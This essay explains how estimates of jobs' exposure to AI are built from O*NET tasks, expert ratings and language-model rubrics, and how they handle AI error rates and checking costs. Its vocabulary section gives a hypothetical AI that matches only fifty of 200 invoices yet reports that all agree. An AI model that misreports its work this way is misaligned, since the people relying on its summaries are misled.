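# How estimates of jobs' exposure to AI are made, and what they assume about AI reliability

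## What an exposure estimate is and where reliability enters

An AI exposure estimate measures how much of the work in a job AI could do or substantially speed up. Economists list the tasks that make up an occupation, score each task, and combine the scores into a number for the whole job. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) notes that the OECD, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on such estimates to describe which workers AI may affect. The paper is about how much the answer depends on the design of the measure.

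Headline estimates of jobs' exposure to AI range from a few per cent to 80%. Some of that spread comes from counting different things. Some may come from how the estimates treat AI mistakes, since each has to assume something about how often AI systems make them, whether anyone notices, and how much harm the unnoticed ones do.

### Work as a list of tasks

The approach goes back to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who tried to explain in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* why firms that bought computers also wanted more educated workers. They described work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, doing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which a computer could perform.

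Their answer turned on rules. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were both nonroutine in 2003. Computers substitute for workers in routine tasks and complement them in nonroutine ones, so that a lawyer with better search tools does better legal research. The formal version is short:

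Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵃ × Nᵃ

Q is output, R is routine labour, N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Computer capital substitutes one for one for routine labour. As computers get cheaper, the wage for routine work falls with their price, and the growing supply of routine input makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive.

The equation has no term for a computer's mistakes. Leaving this out was reasonable in 2003, because Autor and colleagues were modelling machines that carry out stored instructions quickly and accurately. The language models behind most recent exposure estimates generate output by prediction, and the same model can handle one invoice correctly and get the next one wrong. Anyone who applies the task framework to these models has to add an assumption about errors or implicitly assume there are none.

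The 2003 paper also notes that a machine can take over work without copying everything a person does. Cash machines replaced many of the functions of bank tellers even though they could not verify a signature. Much of the change happens within occupations whose titles stay the same. The paper's model explained 60% of the estimated shift in US demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and changes in tasks within such occupations accounted for almost half of the explained shift. A score for a whole job, with no task detail, would miss these changes.

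### O\*NET

Most studies take their task list from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O\*NET recognises 1,016 occupational titles and holds data on 923 of them. Mouchel and colleagues used release 30.2 of February 2026, which contains 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task. Researchers speak of "pairs" because the same task wording can appear under several occupations. The current release, 31.0 of August 2026, has 18,838 task statements, according to O\*NET's *Task Statements* page, so small differences in task counts between studies may reflect only their download dates.

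A task statement is a single sentence about one occupation. For example, one statement for teachers of adult basic education covers observing and evaluating students' work to judge their progress. O\*NET also maps tasks to "detailed work activities", which are broader and recur across occupations. It maps this task to "Monitor student performance" and "Evaluate student work". O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file lists 23,850 such links for release 30.2. O\*NET groups the more than 2,000 detailed activities into 325 intermediate and 41 generalized ones. An economist can score every task separately, or score each activity once and apply that score to all the tasks that share it. The second option takes less work, but it hides differences between, say, evaluating a pupil's essay and evaluating a trainee's weld.

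Workers and occupational experts also rate how relevant, important and frequent the tasks are. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0; the rest are "supplemental". Economists can use these ratings to give more weight to the tasks that take up more of the working week. The August 2026 release updated task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), so the ratings for other occupations are older.

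The list describes only American jobs, and only as they are now, and no scoring method can fix these limits. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) points out that earlier technologies mostly changed how firms organise work, rather than simply replacing existing tasks one by one.

### Exposure, automation, adoption and job loss

People often use "exposure", "automation", "adoption" and "job loss" as if they meant the same thing. For example, the task of answering customers' billing queries is exposed if an AI system could do it or substantially speed it up. A firm has automated the task when replies go out without a person writing them. Adoption means the staff use the system, whether to write whole replies or to tidy up their own. Job loss means the firm ends up employing fewer people, which depends on wages, demand, and what else the staff could be doing.

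Exposure to AI, use of AI and automation by AI can differ widely. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) compares exposure with records of use. Of 872 occupations, 93% contain at least one exposed task, but only 64% contain a task that AI is used for in records from the AI company Anthropic. The records cover 2,347 of 17,925 occupation-task pairs. AI was helping a person in 1,626 of those and automating the task in the other 721, or 4% of all pairs.

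Occupations can also rank differently on different measures. Brookings, the Washington research institute, notes in a 2026 review that several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. The review finds the evidence on AI's effect on jobs inconclusive. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell more for young workers in more exposed occupations. Using a government household survey, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less for workers in exposed occupations. Neither result follows from an exposure score, which doesn't account for whether automation would be profitable for a firm or whether lower costs would bring in more customers.

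### The steps of an estimate

Every estimate goes through roughly the same sequence, whether or not its makers describe it that way.

1. Choose the task list. This usually means O\*NET. A list of today's tasks has few entries for work that AI itself creates, such as reviewing AI drafts.
2. Define exposure. The most widely used definition comes from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who wrote *GPTs are GPTs* (2023): a task is exposed if access to a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They separated tasks that the model can speed up alone from tasks that would need further software, and gave the latter half credit. This credit is the integration weight.
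3. Score the tasks. Experts can do it, or a language model following a written rubric. Other researchers test AI output directly or look at records of what people use AI for.
4. Allow for errors, or don't. Many estimates have no separate step for this, and whatever they assume about errors sits inside the definition from step 2.
5. Combine tasks into jobs. Multiply each task's score by its share of working time and add up the results.
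6. Compare the result with other estimates.

An invented example shows how much steps 2 and 5 can matter. An office administrator spends 50% of the week on tasks that a general AI system can speed up on its own (score 1), 30% on tasks that would need further software (score ½), and 20% on tasks that AI does not help with (score 0). The job's exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Scoring the middle group 0 lowers the job's exposure to 0.5, and scoring it 1 raises it to 0.8. Observing AI could not settle which score is right, because the choice is a judgement about how much unbuilt software should count today. Using the 2023 scores, Mouchel and colleagues found that moving this weight from 0 to 1 raises the number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 from 5.5 million to 74.1 million.

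### Five headline numbers

The figures below all describe how much work AI could do or already does. The first comes from Eloundou and colleagues. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of how policy analysts use such numbers, reports it. The last comes from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues), which gives AI agents real freelance-style projects and judges the results.

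| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (19%) | US workers with at least a tenth (at least half) of their tasks exposed | Eloundou and colleagues |
| 64% | Occupations with at least one task that usage records show AI carrying out | *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* |
| 23% | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Mouchel and colleagues |
| 7.6% | Tasks that register as used in Anthropic's records of its Claude system | Mouchel and colleagues |
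| 2.5% | Sampled remote-work tasks that AI agents completed acceptably in 2025 | Remote Labor Index |

Much of the disagreement between these figures disappears once each is labelled with what it measures. The 80% and the 19% come from applying two cut-offs to the same set of scores. The 64% and the 7.6% both rest on Anthropic's records, but the 64% includes a whole occupation as soon as one of its tasks qualifies. The 2.5% covers finished pieces of work with nobody available to fix them, and it dates from 2025, before the current generation of models.

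Some disagreement between exposure measures remains. The ILO compared how seven measures correlate with wages. The correlations ranged from −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2017 measure, which predates generative AI, to +0.54 for a measure by Felten and colleagues. Differences in age or subject matter are less likely to explain a newer result. Yin and colleagues had three recent language models apply the 2023 rubric. According to Lund and colleagues, the models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Because the tasks and the written definition were the same, the models must have filled in something that the definition leaves open.

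### The vocabulary of reliability

An exposure estimate leaves open what happens when the AI gets a task wrong. Six terms cover most of the ways this can vary. The examples all concern an AI system that enters supplier invoices into a firm's accounts.

- The error rate (p) is the share of attempts on which the output is not acceptable. If the system posts 10 of 200 invoices to the wrong account, p is 5%.
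- The detection rate (d) is the share of those errors that human checking catches. A bookkeeper who spots 8 of the 10 has a detection rate of 80%, and two wrong entries stay in the books.
- The checking cost (V) is the cost of having a person review the output once, here perhaps two minutes of the bookkeeper's time per invoice.
- The failure loss (L) is the damage done when an error gets through unnoticed, for instance when the firm pays a supplier twice and has to recover the money.
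- A capability failure is an error the system makes because it could not do the task. It misreads the total on a blurred scan.
- An alignment-related failure is an error in which the system does something other than what the user asked, or misreports what it did, although it could have done better. The user asks for a match between every invoice and its purchase order; the system matches the first fifty and returns a summary stating that all 200 agree.

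Checking can take a long time even when the error rate is low. To find the errors in 10 of the 200 invoices, the bookkeeper has to look at all of them, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each.

Researchers draw the line between the last two terms in different places. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, reserves misalignment for a system that is "capable" of a task but "chooses" not to do it, and treats a system that lacks the ability as incompetent. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a much broader usage, in which any shortfall in doing what people want counts as misalignment. The narrow usage is more useful here because, on the broad one, alignment would explain every error by definition, and we could not meaningfully ask whether it explains the gaps between exposure estimates.

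Some evidence suggests that the narrow distinction is real. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 14 models performed almost equally well on a shopping task but differed nearly threefold in how well they identified what the user wanted. On two more demanding sets of tasks, 39% of the variation between models in that skill was unrelated to their capability, though the statistical support was borderline for one set. Misunderstanding a request is also only one of the failures the term covers, and a milder one than a false report.

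Occasional errors are hard to classify. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper on how errors change as models improve, distinguishes consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome from inconsistency, and finds that more capable models become more consistent on easy tasks and less consistent on hard ones. A system that gets nineteen of twenty invoices right can evidently do the task, but its one error need not mean that it had a different aim. It makes most sense to class such errors as capability failures, unless the system also misreports what it did.

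### Three questions for any method

Three questions apply to any exposure estimate: what error rate does it assume, who checks the output, and who bears the consequences when an error gets through?

Under the 2023 definition, whether a task is exposed can depend on how long it takes to check the AI's work. Suppose a monthly report takes an hour to write by hand, and an AI system drafts it in five minutes. If checking the draft takes 20 minutes, the total is 25 minutes, which is within the half-hour limit, so the task is exposed. If checking takes 40 minutes, the total is 45 and the task isn't exposed. A scorer who forgets about checking will mark the task as exposed in both cases, and readers can't tell from the score whether the scorer considered checking. "No loss of quality" could mean that the scorer assumed the chance of an error, p, was close to zero, or that a person would catch the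 errors within the half-hour limit.

Exposure estimates rarely account for who bears the consequences of an error. A wrong sentence in an internal memo needs a correction, while a wrong figure in a tax return can lead to a penalty, but the two tasks get the same score if AI saves the same amount of time on each. O\*NET has a relevant rating, ["Consequence of Error"](O\*NET), among the 57 features of working conditions that its *Work Context* file covers for 894 occupations. But each occupation gets only one rating, so a payroll clerk's tax filings and meeting notes get the same value. Mouchel and colleagues gave their scoring models six O\*NET ratings of this type, including the importance of being exact, but not "Consequence of Error".

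## Scoring tasks by asking experts

The most direct way to score a job for exposure is to ask people who know what the technology can do. Asking specialists about all of O\*NET's roughly 18,000 tasks would cost too much, so most researchers collect ratings for a small sample and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The scores depend as much on how the question is worded and how the model extends the ratings to unrated tasks as on the experts.

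### Seventy labels and the 47% figure

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US workers held jobs at high risk of computerisation, and most later work responds to that estimate. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). They asked whether someone with enough data could specify the job's tasks well enough for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about, and gave an occupation a 1 only if they judged all of its tasks automatable.

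To extend the labels to 702 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET ratings that describe what machines found hard. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped spaces), two creativity (originality, fine arts) and four social skill (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). They then trained a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from the ratings. The classifier gives each occupation a score f and turns it into a probability:

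P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

A score of zero means a 50% probability of automation, and higher scores push the probability towards 100%. In the version of the model Frey and Osborne chose, the effect of one rating can depend on the others, and a rating such as originality might matter only above a certain level. They trained the model on half of the 70 labels, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They counted occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk, and these made up 47% of employment. Another 19% fell in the middle band and 33% in the low one.

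The test shows that the nine ratings predict the labellers' judgments, but not that those judgments were right, and it covers only occupations the labellers already found easy to classify. Frey and Osborne described the 47% as jobs that equipment could potentially take over in "perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to estimate how many it actually would.

They discussed reliability mainly for robots, noting that robots handled small variations poorly in tasks repeated thousands of times a day and were poor at recovering from mistakes such as dropping an object. The nine ratings don't include O\*NET's "Consequence of Error" rating, and none of them measures how often a system may fail or how serious a failure would be. A label of 1 means that equipment can perform the tasks, but no standard of performance is stated.

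### Why the same labels gave 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They assigned Frey and Osborne's existing probabilities to individual workers, using an OECD survey in which workers report what they do on the job. People often describe the study as asking Frey and Osborne's question about tasks instead of occupations, but it collected no new expert judgments.

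1. They matched each American in the survey to the probabilities for his or her occupation. The survey records only broad occupational groups, so each person matched several.
2. They ran a regression of those probabilities on the tasks people reported, along with education, income, gender, firm size and other characteristics.
3. They predicted a probability for each person, gave more weight to the matches closest to the prediction, and re-ran the regression until the weights settled.
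4. They applied the finished model to workers in other countries. The share of jobs at high risk ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

They argue that the fall occurs because people in supposedly high-risk occupations still do some work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. That is plausible, but part of the fall probably comes from the regression itself. Its predictions usually cluster closer to the average than the values it was fitted to, so fewer of them exceed a fixed 70% threshold.

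The number of workers counted as high risk can change even when nobody's view of the technology does. Suppose a clerical occupation has a probability of 75%, so all its workers count as high risk. If the model instead predicts 68% for the two thirds who deal with customers and 89% for the rest, the average is still 75%, but two thirds of the clerks no longer count as high risk.

OECD researchers later repeated the exercise for 32 countries with finer occupational categories and got 14%, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). All three figures are based on the same 70 labels, so they differ because of how each team turned occupations into jobs, not because of how well machines perform.

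### Tolerance for error as a feature of the task

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell took a different approach in *Science* in December 2017. They wrote down what makes a task suitable for machine learning, so that raters could judge the task's features one at a time. MIT IDE's *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), a notice of the article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, points readers to a 21-item rubric. The article itself sets out eight criteria:

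- The task maps well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs.
- Large digital sets of examples exist, or someone could create them.
- The task gives clear feedback, with goals and measures that people can define.
- It needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on broad background knowledge or common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision.
- The task tolerates error and does not need provably correct or optimal answers.
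- The thing the system has to learn does not change quickly.
- The task needs no specialised dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The sixth criterion, tolerance for error, is an early explicit treatment of reliability in this literature. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell reasoned that machine-learning systems reach their answers statistically and rarely get everything right, so they suit work that can tolerate some mistakes. Recommending a film is work of this kind, unlike approving a drug dose.

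Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, turned the criteria into scores. They extended the expert-written rubric to 23 statements and had crowd workers on CrowdFlower rate O\*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities against each one, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then used the activity scores to score 18,156 tasks and 964 occupations.

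Whether a system's errors are acceptable in a task depends on how many errors the task can bear and how many the system makes. The raters judged only the first, by saying how strongly they agreed that the task tolerates error. Nobody measured a system's error rate on, say, billing records and asked whether it was acceptable. In the terms of the previous section, the criterion is a rough stand-in for the failure loss (L), and the rubric leaves out the error rate (p). If a new model cut the error rate from 20% to 1%, the task's score would stay the same until somebody revised the rubric. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the rubric needs updating as the technology changes. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a late-2023 survey that did collect the required accuracy for each of a set of computer vision tasks.

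Averaging the answers weakens the criterion further. If the 23 statements count equally, moving one answer from one end of the scale to the other changes a task's score by 4/23, or about 0.17 points, which is just over half the standard deviation across tasks (0.31). A task where mistakes are unacceptable can therefore still score well if it satisfies the other statements.

The occupation scores are also bunched together, with half of them between 3.40 and 3.50, so small differences in ratings can reorder occupations. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest at 3.90, just ahead of morticians and funeral directors at 3.89, and massage therapists scored lowest at 2.78. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that most occupations contain some suitable tasks and few if any consist entirely of them, a finding that holds up better than the ranking.

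### Linking AI applications to human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans used abilities instead of tasks. Their first version, in 2018, linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed these methods. Felten's team drew the links themselves, with advice from computer science PhD students. For the 2021 version, they crowdsourced the links, asking respondents how far each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition or translation, related to each of 52 abilities, such as written comprehension or manual dexterity.

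Adding up an ability's ten relatedness scores gives its exposure, A. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

Exposure = Σ (A × w) / Σ w

The weight w is the level of the ability the occupation needs, multiplied by the ability's importance in that occupation, both from O\*NET. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities that are related to many AI applications.

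Benchmarks measure how often a system gets the answer right, so the 2018 version started from something close to an error rate. The 2021 version used crowd ratings of relatedness, which doesn't depend on the error rate. Translation software is related to written comprehension whether it mistranslates one sentence in three or one in a thousand. Felten and colleagues rank occupations but give no threshold above which AI could do the work.

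The choice of inputs also helps explain why, in the ILO's comparison, this measure rises with wages while Frey and Osborne's falls. Well-paid jobs rely on reading, reasoning and writing, which the ten applications mostly concern. These jobs also require the originality and social skill that Frey and Osborne treated as barriers to automation.

### Asking 156 specialists about single tasks

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, went back to experts and asked about individual tasks. They surveyed 156 specialists in machine learning, robotics and related fields and collected 4,599 ratings. Each expert saw five occupations, with the five most important tasks of each, and answered the question "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" The options were:

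- 1: not automatable today
- 2: mostly not automatable, with a human doing most of the work
- 3: mostly automatable, with a human still needed
- 4: completely automatable today

They could also answer "unsure". Asking about the present spared the experts from forecasting.

Reliability would matter most for the third option, but its wording doesn't specify whether a human is "still needed" to do the hard fifth of the task or to check all of it. These require very different amounts of human work. Air traffic controllers scored 2.93, close to "mostly automatable". An expert could reasonably think that software can sequence aircraft but should not do so unsupervised, and the scale has no way to record both judgments.

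The researchers combined the ratings with a method that gives more weight to experts whose answers tend to agree with the others', then trained a model to extend them to 2,067 work activities. The model learns from 120 O\*NET ratings of skills, knowledge and abilities. O\*NET rates these for occupations, not tasks, so each task is given the profile of the whole job. Filing notes and comforting a distressed client have the same profile if the same counsellor does both. An activity's profile is the average over the occupations that perform it.

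This limits how much the model can learn. Its predictions came within half a point of the experts' score for 64.5% of activities, compared with 57.5% for guessing the average score every time. Most of the more than 2,000 activity scores are such predictions, so they are only slightly better than using the average for every activity.

### Asking the people who do the work

The experts who score tasks may be technologists, who know the systems, or practitioners, who know the job. *Towards better healthcare* (Frühwirt and Duckworth, 2019) gave the same question and four-point scale to 150 health-care practitioners, who rated the activities of their own professions. Across 191 health-care activities, the practitioners' scores averaged 2.26 and the technologists' 2.54. The two groups differed by more than these averages show, with each sometimes giving the higher score.

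| Activity | Practitioners | Technologists |
|---|---|---|
| Process medical billing information | 2.57 | 3.31 |
| Enter patient or treatment data into computers | 2.57 | 3.21 |
| Operate on patients to treat conditions | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| Maintain client records | 2.15 | 1.82 |
| Counsel clients on mental health or personal achievement | 1.75 | 1.38 |

Practitioners were more doubtful about billing, data entry and surgery, and less doubtful about counselling. Their scores also cover a much narrower range, from 1.75 to 2.57. The model may account for some of this narrowness, because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average.

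The technologists' column rates operating on patients as far more automatable than keeping client records. Probably no expert believed this. The likely cause is that each task inherits the profile of the jobs that include it. People who "maintain client records" tend to be counsellors and social workers, and the model scores their paperwork much like their counselling.

Practitioners tended to rate activities as more automatable if they wanted to hand them over, though the correlation was modest (0.29). Frühwirt and Duckworth suggest that personal preference may be influencing the ratings.

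*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked workers and AI experts to rate the same tasks. Its database, WORKBank, holds ratings of 844 computer-based tasks from 52 AI experts and 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, collected between January and May 2025. The questions for workers included how much they would want AI to do a task if it could do it completely, and how much human collaboration the task would need if AI assisted, on a scale from H1 (the AI handles it alone) to H5 (the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement). The experts used the same scales to rate what current systems could do and how much human involvement they required.

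Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if both had picked at random among the five levels. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than experts thought necessary. The experts did not agree closely among themselves either, even though the team ran extra reviews to keep ratings of the same task close together. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.54 on capability and 0.51 on human involvement.

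Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as the level of involvement they *want*, but the question was how much the task would *need*. So the gap could mean that workers like to stay in control, or that they know about failures the experts cannot see. Some evidence supports the second reading. Of the workers who voiced worries about AI in interviews, 45% mentioned its accuracy, capability or reliability, about twice the share who mentioned losing their job. One who used AI as a research assistant said, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy."

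The question about wanting automation, by contrast, leaves out reliability because it assumes that the AI can do the task completely. The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. That share rose to about 40% for 238 of the tasks, but the researchers chose those tasks partly because workers agreed about them.

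For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers the WORKBank questions about 171 tasks. The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted to delegate it and the less human involvement they thought it needed. The tasks that felt pointless included processing loan applications and preparing legal documents, where errors can be expensive. Ghia and colleagues say that they measured perceived rather than technical feasibility.

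Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, also surveyed 197 developers, but about the personality an AI system should have. They measured exposure using patents. To extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, they had language models imitate the workers and developers, whereas Frey and Osborne used a classifier to extend theirs.

### How expert ratings go wrong

For the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, 12 computer scientists rated 13 tasks in July 2022. The tasks came from exams that certify workers in six occupations, including cosmetology, nursing and metalwork. The experts rated how confident they were that AI could carry out each task, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. One expert's answers averaged 30% and another's 73%. At least seven of the twelve gave the same yes-or-no verdict on nine tasks, but not on the other four.

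Many of the experts did not know the jobs, and some searched the internet to find out what nursing and cosmetic procedures involve. One exam task was to build a 3D model of a part, but the description did not identify the part. Experts filled such gaps with their own assumptions. Some had in mind a general-purpose system and others a specialised one, and a robot that works in a factory may fail in someone's home. Two experts could therefore agree entirely about the technology and still give different ratings.

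The experts also had no quality standard to apply. In a follow-up that September, the OECD asked them to compare AI's capabilities with what each task requires of a person. The experts replied that the OECD needed to define whether "better" meant more accurate, faster or something else, and that they could not tell what "human-level" meant. Many answered "don't know".

The July scale has a related flaw. An answer of 75% records how sure the expert is that AI can do the task, though it looks like a success rate. An expert who is certain that a system gets three cases in four right has no suitable answer to give. Readers therefore can't get the error rate (p) from a scale like this.

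The experts themselves brought up AI errors when discussing tasks with many steps. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a ten-step task without error only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An expert who pictures the steps one by one may rate the task as feasible, while another who pictures the finished product may not.

The wording of a task also appears to affect its rating. Experts rated most tasks with short descriptions higher than those with long ones. In cosmetology, a briefly described manicure scored 35% and a fully described chemical wave 19%. The OECD could not tell whether the short descriptions left out difficulties or simply belonged to easier tasks, and with 13 tasks the evidence is only suggestive. Still, the same problem could affect studies that use O\*NET, which describes every task in a single sentence.

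Forecasts are even less well defined. Epoch AI describes a 2018 survey of 203 attendees at machine-learning conferences that did not define "automatable". Respondents estimated that about 20% of tasks were already automatable and that 60% would be within ten years, but individual ten-year forecasts ranged from 10% to 100%. Some of that range must reflect real disagreement about AI, though without a definition it is impossible to tell how much.

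Ratings also go out of date. The OECD's experts gave their ratings a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and in later meetings they said it had closed part of the gap on language and reasoning tasks they had marked as difficult.

Epoch AI compared several measures of exposure and found "remarkably little agreement" between them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) also found marked differences, and averaged five projections to give career-seekers a steadier estimate. Averaging reduces random noise, but it helps less when the raters behind several of the scores left out the same thing, such as how often the system may be wrong.

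Researchers have tried to fix the method in two ways. One is to have people grade actual AI output, as workers with experience in the occupation do in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). The other is to include a quality standard in the question, as Eloundou and colleagues did in their 2023 rubric, which counts time savings only when quality does not fall.

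## Scoring tasks with a rubric and a language model

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) replaced the expert panel with a rubric, short written instructions that a person or a language model can apply to any task. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose models they were assessing. A version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2024, and its scores are now the usual starting point for research on AI and jobs. The assumptions about AI mistakes behind those scores depend mostly on the phrase "equivalent quality" in the rubric.

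### Four classes and a time test

The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the usual software for the task and access to "the most powerful OpenAI large language model". The model handles only text, with up to 2,000 words of context, and has no information from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The rater then gives the task one of four labels.

- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot halve the time the task takes at equivalent quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also go here.
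- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, through a chat window, can at least halve the time at equivalent quality. Examples are translating a text, summarising a medium-length document or writing code to a specification.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would halve the time. One example is a tool that suggests live replies to customer-service staff.
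- **E3, exposure through images.** The task gets significantly faster if the model can also view, caption and create images, as when someone needs the text from a scanned PDF.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it because raters could easily interpret it. They set it high partly because they guessed that real time savings would be smaller than their estimates. In their own trial labelling, the tasks that met the threshold were roughly those where the software could do the core of the work or nearly all of it.

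For its analysis, "GPTs are GPTs" merges E3 into E2 and gives each occupation three scores. The lowest, α, counts only direct exposure (E1). The middle one, β, adds integration-dependent exposure (E2) at half credit, and the highest, ζ, counts both in full. On the human labels, 15% of tasks are E1 and 32% are E2 or E3, so α is 0.15, β is 0.15 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.31, and ζ is 0.47.

GPT-4 applied the rubric to all 19,265 tasks in the O\*NET release of the time, each with its occupation. Human raters applied it to the 2,087 detailed work activities and only some of the tasks. The researchers labelled the plainly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work labelled the rest. These raters mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who cashes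 cheques in person and an online merchant who sends confirmation emails.

### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

Eloundou and colleagues compared the human labels with GPT-4's, and also GPT-4's labels under two slightly different versions of the prompt.

| Score | People and GPT-4: same label | Correlation | GPT-4, two prompts: same label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (direct only) | 80.8% | 0.22 | 91.1% | 0.61 |
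| β (half credit) | 65.6% | 0.59 | 76.0% | 0.71 |
| ζ (full credit) | 82.1% | 0.65 | 82.4% | 0.68 |

The 80.8% agreement between people and GPT-4 mostly reflects how rare the E1 label is. If each had given E1 to 15% of tasks at random, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time. The correlation of 0.22 is a better measure of their agreement. They found about the same number of directly exposed tasks but largely disagreed about which ones.

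GPT-4's average β across 750 occupations also depended on the prompt, at 0.33 with one version and 0.26 with a slightly different one. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's labels shift with the wording, order and examples in the prompt, and they tuned the prompt to agree better with a sample of human labels. They treat neither the human labels nor GPT-4's as the truth.

The human raters and GPT-4 agree more closely on whole occupations than on single tasks, because many of their differences cancel out when task scores are averaged. But they still disagree at the top of the scale. On the ζ score, the human raters classed 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 classed 86.

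The headline figures, which use β, are that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half exposed. Based on the human labels, about 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% do when added software is counted in full.

These scores are judgments about the systems of early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on models from the GPT-3.5 family. Mouchel and colleagues note that employment studies from 2026 still use them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous? (2026)*, which compares exposure with working conditions, uses GPT-4's β as its main measure of exposure to language models and leaves out the human ratings. Lund and colleagues trace the scores through a series of later studies and find that these studies often omit the limits Eloundou and colleagues stated.

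### What "equivalent quality" assumes

A footnote in the paper defines equivalent quality as output whose recipient "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". This tests the recipient's reaction, which can differ from accuracy in both directions. A flawless condolence letter may fail because the family would mind that a machine wrote it. A will with a defective clause may pass because the client cannot spot the defect, even if the heirs discover it twenty years later.

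An error may also hurt someone other than the recipient. If an AI system drafts a tenant reference and gets the payment history wrong, the landlord who reads it may not notice, and the applicant loses the flat. The definition doesn't account for the failure loss (L) or who bears it.

The rubric also has no rule for handling an error rate. Suppose a model writes nine good product descriptions out of ten. One rater could call that equivalent quality because a tired copywriter does no better. Another could refuse because the tenth description is wrong, and a third could assume that the worker will fix it. The label doesn't record which view the rater took.

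Checking time matters just as much, as the earlier example of the monthly report showed, but neither the rubric's definitions nor its worked examples mention how long checking takes. A simple formula combines it with the error rate. Say a task takes T minutes by hand, prompting takes g minutes, and checking takes V. The output is wrong with probability p, the worker catches a share d of the errors, and she redoes those outputs by hand. The task then passes the time test if

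g + V + p × d × T ≤ T / 2

If a one-hour task needs five minutes of prompting and 10 minutes of checking, and the worker catches every error, the task passes as long as the model fails no more than one time in four. If checking takes 20 minutes, the limit is one time in twelve. Two raters could therefore agree about the model's error rate and still give different labels because they assumed different checking times.

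Under this formula, sloppy checking makes a task look more exposed. Suppose checking takes 10 minutes and the model fails 40% of the time. A worker who catches every error needs 39 minutes on average, so the task fails the test, but it passes if the worker misses half the errors, because the average falls to 27 minutes. The quality condition is supposed to prevent this, but the footnote makes it depend on whether the recipient notices.

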